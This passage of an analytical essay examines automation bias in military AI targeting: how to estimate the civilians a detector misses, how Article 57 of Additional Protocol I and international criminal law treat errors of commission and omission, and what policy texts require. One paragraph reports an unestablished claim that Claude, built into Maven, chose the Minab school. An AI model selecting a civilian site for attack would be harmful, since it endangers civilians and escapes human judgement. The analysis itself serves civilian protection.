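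Software with an elusion rate of 2% can still miss far more than 2% of the clips with people. Suppose that 1,640 of the 2,000 marked clips show people. Adding the 360 that the software missed gives a total of about 2,000 clips with people, so it missed about 18% of them. The elusion rate is low mainly because most clips show nobody.

Even if reviewers found no one in the sample, the software could still have missed people. As a rough rule, if none of the n clips in a sample contains a person, the share of clips with people in the full set could still be as high as about 3/n. For a sample of 600 clips, that is 0.5%, or as many as 90 clips in the full set.

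The analysts will also miss some people. If they find only two-thirds of those present, the count should be 18 clips instead of 12, and the estimate rises from 360 to 540. At least two analysts should therefore search each sampled clip separately, without the software's marks or a tight deadline. If each search takes two minutes, 600 clips take 20 hours of work with one analyst per clip and 40 with two.

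An average miss rate can hide poor performance in the conditions that matter most. The software might miss few people by day and many at night, so the military should sample night video, crowded areas and places close to recent strikes separately. The same sampling could cover objects that the software did not nominate, which would help the military estimate how many hostile vehicles never reached review.

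Reviewing a sample of unflagged clips will rarely save a particular family, because most clips are never in the sample. A commander can use the results to judge how far to trust a screen with no flags, and whether to stop using the software in certain conditions.

### When a civilian detector reduces total harm

These remedies address the risk of omission errors, but a detector can cause such errors and still save lives. If it marks enough civilians whom reviewers would have missed without it, that can outweigh the harm from reviewers searching the rest of the scene less carefully.

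For a given set of attacks, the share of civilians found depends on four quantities:

**Share found = (share marked × chance the reviewer acts on a mark) + (share unmarked × chance the reviewer finds them unprompted)**

The detector helps if this share is higher than the share reviewers would find without it. Suppose civilians are visible at 100 sites, and reviewers would find them at 60 on plain video and act on 95% of the detector's correct marks. The table shows the number of sites where reviewers would find civilians with each of two detectors.

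| What reviewers do at unmarked sites | Detector marks 80 of 100 | Detector marks 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Find 60% of the civilians, as they would on plain video | 88 | About 78 |
| Find 30% | 82 | About 63 |
| Stop searching and find none | 76 | About 48 |

Reviewers using the better detector exceed the unaided 60 even if they stop searching for unmarked civilians, but those using the weaker one have to keep searching to do so. In this example, a detector has to mark more than about 63% of the civilians to make up for a complete loss of unprompted search. The first row is probably too optimistic, because the civilians a detector misses are likely to be harder for people to see as well.

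The calculation also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. With the better detector, reviewers who find 30% of unmarked civilians overlook civilians at 18 sites instead of 40. If faster targeting increases the number of similar attacks by a factor of more than about 2.2, the total is higher than it was without the software. With the weaker detector, an increase of about 7% is enough. The benefit also shrinks if commanders accept more dangerous strikes because the screen seems to show nobody is there.

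Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that there is no evidence that AI targeting is reducing civilian deaths, and that precision helps little if speed and volume leave no time to catch mistakes. Their evidence mostly concerns systems that nominate targets, so it makes a weaker case against systems that detect civilians. They also treat it as increasingly certain that Claude, a language model built into Maven, chose the Minab school, which later reporting has not established.

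Experiments have given conflicting results on whether marks help people detect the marked items. In the breast-screening study, readers did slightly worse with the software even on the cancers it had marked, though the difference may have been due to chance. If a tool for detecting civilians worked like that, it would do harm even before anyone became complacent. The soldiers Reiner and colleagues tested did better with an aid, and their task was closer to a drone operator's.

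A military could measure all of this before relying on a detector. It could use elusion testing to estimate how many civilians the software leaves unmarked, planted cases to see how reviewers respond with and without marks, and sessions on plain video to set a baseline. The number of attacks has to come from operational records, and a commander who wants the detector to protect civilians would need to keep tracking that number after the software is introduced.

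## Does the law treat the two errors differently?

The law of armed conflict imposes duties that cover errors of both commission and omission, though it doesn't mention either term. Attackers must verify their target, which guards mainly against commission errors. They must also consider whom else the attack may harm, which requires the kind of search that prevents omission errors. Criminal law covers much less. The International Criminal Court would probably convict neither an operator who honestly trusted a wrong label nor one who never noticed a family nearby, and the second would be even harder to prosecute. None of the main policy texts on military AI separates the two errors.

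### The duties in Article 57

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists in Article 57 the precautions that an attacker must take.

| Duty | In the invented scenes | Error it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations | Keep watching the area around the launcher after approving the strike | Omission |
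| "Do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military | Enlarge the picture and see the bus's windows | Commission |
| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Use a smaller weapon, or wait until the family has passed | Omission |
| Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Look for people near the launcher before deciding | Omission |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the expected harm is excessive | Stop when someone notices the windows or the family | Either, once someone has noticed |

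More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain and Australia. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Just Security nevertheless describes Article 57 as customary law, which binds states through their general practice whether or not they have joined the treaty. It adds that the United States considers the obligation to hit only military targets met if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful.

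What is "feasible" depends on the time and resources available. A Patriot crew with less than a minute could do little to verify a track, while planners checking a fixed building on an old target list could do much more.

The legal duties do not match the two errors exactly, because the duties depend on whether a mistake concerns the target or the people around it, while the psychological definitions depend on whether the machine gave a cue. Attackers must also verify that a target has no special protection, so the duty to verify covers a hospital that is missing from the no-strike list, even though the missing entry is an opportunity for an omission error. A false "0 civilians" on the screen leads to a commission error, but it distorts the estimate of civilian harm rather than the identification of the target.

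Article 57 must imply some duty to search for civilians, though it does not expressly state one. Otherwise, attackers who had not looked could claim to expect no harm, and the most careless would have to do the least to comply. The treaty does not specify how long the search should last or who should do it.

Another rule in the protocol requires attackers to presume that a building such as a school has no military use if there is doubt. This rule helps less than it seems to, because a confident label can remove the doubt, and the doubt never arises if the operator has not noticed the building.

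### Can a civilian "become apparent" if nobody looks?

Article 57 places the verification duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but does not say who must cancel one. The duty to cancel therefore seems to apply to anyone able to stop the attack, including a pilot or drone operator. It is also unclear to whom the problem must be apparent.

On a narrow reading, something is "apparent" only if someone has actually noticed it. The operator who never looked at the wall then had no duty to cancel, while a more attentive colleague who saw the family might have had one. On a broad reading, it is enough that a reasonably attentive operator would have noticed. This avoids rewarding inattention, but people do not usually call something apparent when nobody has perceived it.

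The narrow reading fits the text better and still gives the family some protection. Failing to look can breach the duty of constant care, and continuing the attack after seeing the family can breach the duty to cancel if the expected harm is excessive. Just Security says that constant care applies throughout planning and execution, so the obligation to watch continues after approval. But "constant care" is vague, so it is easier to show that an operator ignored a family they had seen than to show that they should have searched for another ten seconds.

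The choice of reading would matter in a case like the 2021 Kabul strike, where a child was visible on the video but easy to miss. Under the narrow reading, investigators would ask whether anyone saw the child, and under the broad one, whether a competent observer with the same screen and workload would have. Neither reading covers a family in a cellar whom no sensor has detected, although the attackers might have breached another duty if they could feasibly have found out who was there.

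If software marks the family but nobody reads the mark, the family has not become apparent on the narrow reading, because a machine's mark does not count as a person's knowledge. The mark would still be strong evidence that the operator failed to take care, and would make a claim not to have seen the family harder to believe.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a crime. The International Criminal Court usually requires proof of intent and knowledge, so to convict someone of attacking civilians, it must find that the accused knew the victims were civilians and meant to attack them. Coco concludes that an operator who accepts a machine's wrong identification will usually lack that knowledge. An honest mistake need not be reasonable, though judges may treat a very unreasonable one as a sign of dishonesty.

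The operator who mistook the bus for a launcher would therefore probably be acquitted. For a human on the loop, a court would first have to decide whether merely failing to override a machine counts as directing an attack.

The operator who missed the family attacked a lawful target, so the relevant crime would be launching an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The court's detailed definition requires the accused to have personally judged the harm to be excessive. Coco thinks someone who overtrusted the machine will probably not have made that judgement, and an operator who didn't notice any civilians had no civilian harm to assess.

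A prosecutor would also have difficulty with the family's deaths because, even if the operator had seen them, a court might decide that the deaths were not clearly excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the launcher. Targeting a bus full of civilians would be unlawful whatever the military advantage.

Some courts and national laws require less than intent and knowledge, and Coco examines whether those standards would cover an operator affected by automation bias. The table applies them to both scenes, assuming the other elements of a crime are present.

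| Mental state required | Operator who trusted the label | Operator who missed the family |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not met, because they believed it was a launcher | Not met, because they knew of no civilians |
| Recklessness, or accepting a risk one has foreseen | Met if they suspected the label was wrong and fired anyway | Met if they suspected people were nearby and fired anyway |
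| Negligence, or failing to see a risk one should have seen | Met if a reasonable operator would have checked | Met if a reasonable operator would have searched |

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. One proposal is to treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would cover an operator who thought a vehicle was very probably a bus and avoided enlarging the picture so as not to find out. Coco points out that the operator might still lack intent to attack civilians, and that the International Criminal Court had not adopted this reading.

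The recklessness standard distinguishes the strong form of automation bias from the weak form more clearly than it distinguishes commission from omission. An operator who sees the windows and approves anyway has a specific reason for doubt, and so does one who glimpses figures by the wall and dismisses them as shadows. An operator who never looks knows only in general that software can be wrong. If that were enough for recklessness, almost every approval would be reckless, including correct ones.

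This creates a bad incentive, because checking the picture can expose an operator to more criminal liability than not checking it. A negligence offence would reduce the problem, since an operator could be liable for failing to look. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider such an offence, or one that requires no proof of a mental state, perhaps with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He also thinks liability might make operators more careful, but acknowledges the evidence is disputed. In the experiment with pilots, accountability made no significant difference.

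Coco also mentions a rule that would require operators to explain why they validated a target. This would help catch commission errors, because another person could compare the explanation with the picture. An operator who failed to notice someone by the wall would have nothing to explain unless the rule also required operators to record where they had looked.

Dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, does not require intent to attack civilians. Just Security considers it a more realistic charge for the Minab strike than a war crime. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The charge could cover either error, but only if the duty belonged to someone. The failure is easy to identify if orders assign an analyst to update a building's record,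 but if nobody has the job of searching the area around a target, it is much harder to say who neglected it.

### Commanders and states

Commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes. Just Security describes the test as whether a commander knew of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but conscious disregard is the Statute's test for civilian superiors.

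This lower standard is of limited help because the commander's responsibility depends on a subordinate committing a crime. Coco doubts that there is a crime for the commander to prevent if the operator made an honest mistake and lacked the required mental state. A few scholars have proposed treating the forbidden act itself as enough, even if a machine committed it, but Coco finds no support for this in practice or case law.

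Commanders are also legally responsible for their own decisions. In the Minab case, the reported warnings about old intelligence would be better evidence of recklessness or dereliction than of intent to attack a school. The warnings apparently covered many records, so a prosecutor would still have to show what the commanders understood about the risk.

A state can breach its duties without any individual committing a crime. Suppose one analyst fails to correct a record, another assumes that software has searched the area, and a commander reasonably relies on both. Perhaps none of them was reckless, but together they may have failed to do everything feasible. Just Security treats a failure to verify as a violation separate from hitting a civilian object. State responsibility therefore fits many omission errors better than criminal law does, because the missing search often fell between several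 people's jobs.

States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. This duty is weakest for civilians nobody noticed, because there may be no allegation until someone outside the military makes one.

### Estimates and the reasonable commander

The law judges a commander's assessment of civilian harm by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, argues that AI decision support can weaken this assessment by making it look like a calculation. Dorsey says that weighing civilian lives against military advantage requires judgement about the particular situation, which no formula can supply.

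Dorsey's argument starts with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which predates today's AI systems. Some militaries set this number of expected civilian deaths, below which an attack may go ahead without higher approval. She expects AI to extend this reliance on numbers by producing estimates faster and for more targets. A commander may then stay close to the machine's first figure even when new information suggests a different one, an effect called anchoring. Commanders who repeatedly accept such figures may also lose the skill to make the assessment themselves.

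Her argument is particularly relevant to omission errors, because missing a civilian can lower the estimate enough to remove a safeguard. Suppose the cut-off for review by a senior officer is five expected deaths, and seven people near a target are all likely to die in the attack. If software detects only three of them, the estimate falls below the cut-off and no senior officer reviews the strike. If the software had instead counted two people who were not there, the higher estimate could only have made a review more likely.

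Dorsey presents no experiment showing that commanders anchor on machine estimates, and they might also anchor on a human analyst's figure. She also goes too far in saying that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. Software can give a range or a probability, although the display may show only a single number.

*What is Human in Judgment?* partly disagrees, arguing that errors blamed on the software are often human errors, unless procedures tell operators to follow its output without thinking. On this view, automation bias is mainly a problem of training and design, and the West Point results suggest that military education may help. But those cadets were identifying aircraft, not weighing civilian harm, so their results do not answer Dorsey's argument about proportionality.

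A better reply is that others can check a written estimate, whereas a commander who relies on intuition can underestimate the number of civilians without leaving a record. Dorsey accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians, so the disagreement is mostly about how commanders use the numbers.

Even if commanders used them sensibly, a civilian toll that is predictable across a campaign might never seem "expected" in a single decision, because the law assesses attacks individually. In the earlier example of a civilian detector, 84 sites had no marks and civilians were present at four of them. If each of those four held five civilians, attacks on all 84 sites would endanger 20 unseen civilians, an average of about 0.24 per attack. Yet a commander looking at any one site could reasonably think it was probably empty. A commander who knows the detector's miss rate could add the 0.24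 to each estimate, much as American analysts already do with standard population densities.

### What the policy texts require

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including semi-autonomous ones that cue possible targets for an operator to select. It also requires realistic testing and displays that trained operators can readily understand. But the directive governs weapon systems, so it is less clear whether it applies to separate software that only searches a database or ranks targets.

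The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, also from 2023, covers military AI more broadly but is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the declaration calls for training people who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Those people clearly include anyone who approves nominated targets. But in Skitka's crew experiment, training detectably reduced only commission errors.

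The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has produced the most detailed text. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, asked states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A May 2025 version had instead asked them to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. The earlier wording was more useful in one respect, because it included "detect", and a military can detect omission errors only by measuring what people miss.

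| Text | Does it cover a person approving targets from separate software? | What does it ask for besides a trained person's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not clearly | Testing and understandable displays |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Testing and safeguards against failures |
| UN group's draft (December 2025) | Generally not | Testing, and limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks |

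None of the three distinguishes commission from omission or requires anyone to search for what the software did not flag. The UN draft comes closest to addressing omission, though indirectly, because realistic tests could reveal civilians the software misses, and limits on where a weapon operates could keep it away from them.

The UN group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states weakened it. The final version keeps the requirement for human control and judgement, but drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the automation-bias clause among the cuts. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of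 a preparatory meeting, the group's chair mentions only "a broad range of risk mitigation measures", so these accounts do not show whether the clause survived.

At the same meeting, Russia argued that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. By then, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. But the review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

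A treaty based on the report might not have covered most approval review anyway, because the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. That definition normally excludes a system like Maven when a person decides whether to attack. The ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep the definition as a workable foundation.

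The boundary is not entirely clear, however. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definition covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that is capable of these tasks. Targeting software might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon if it can send targets to one, even if a person approves every target. States might then have to review the software's legality before using it. That review could examine how many civilians the software fails to mark.
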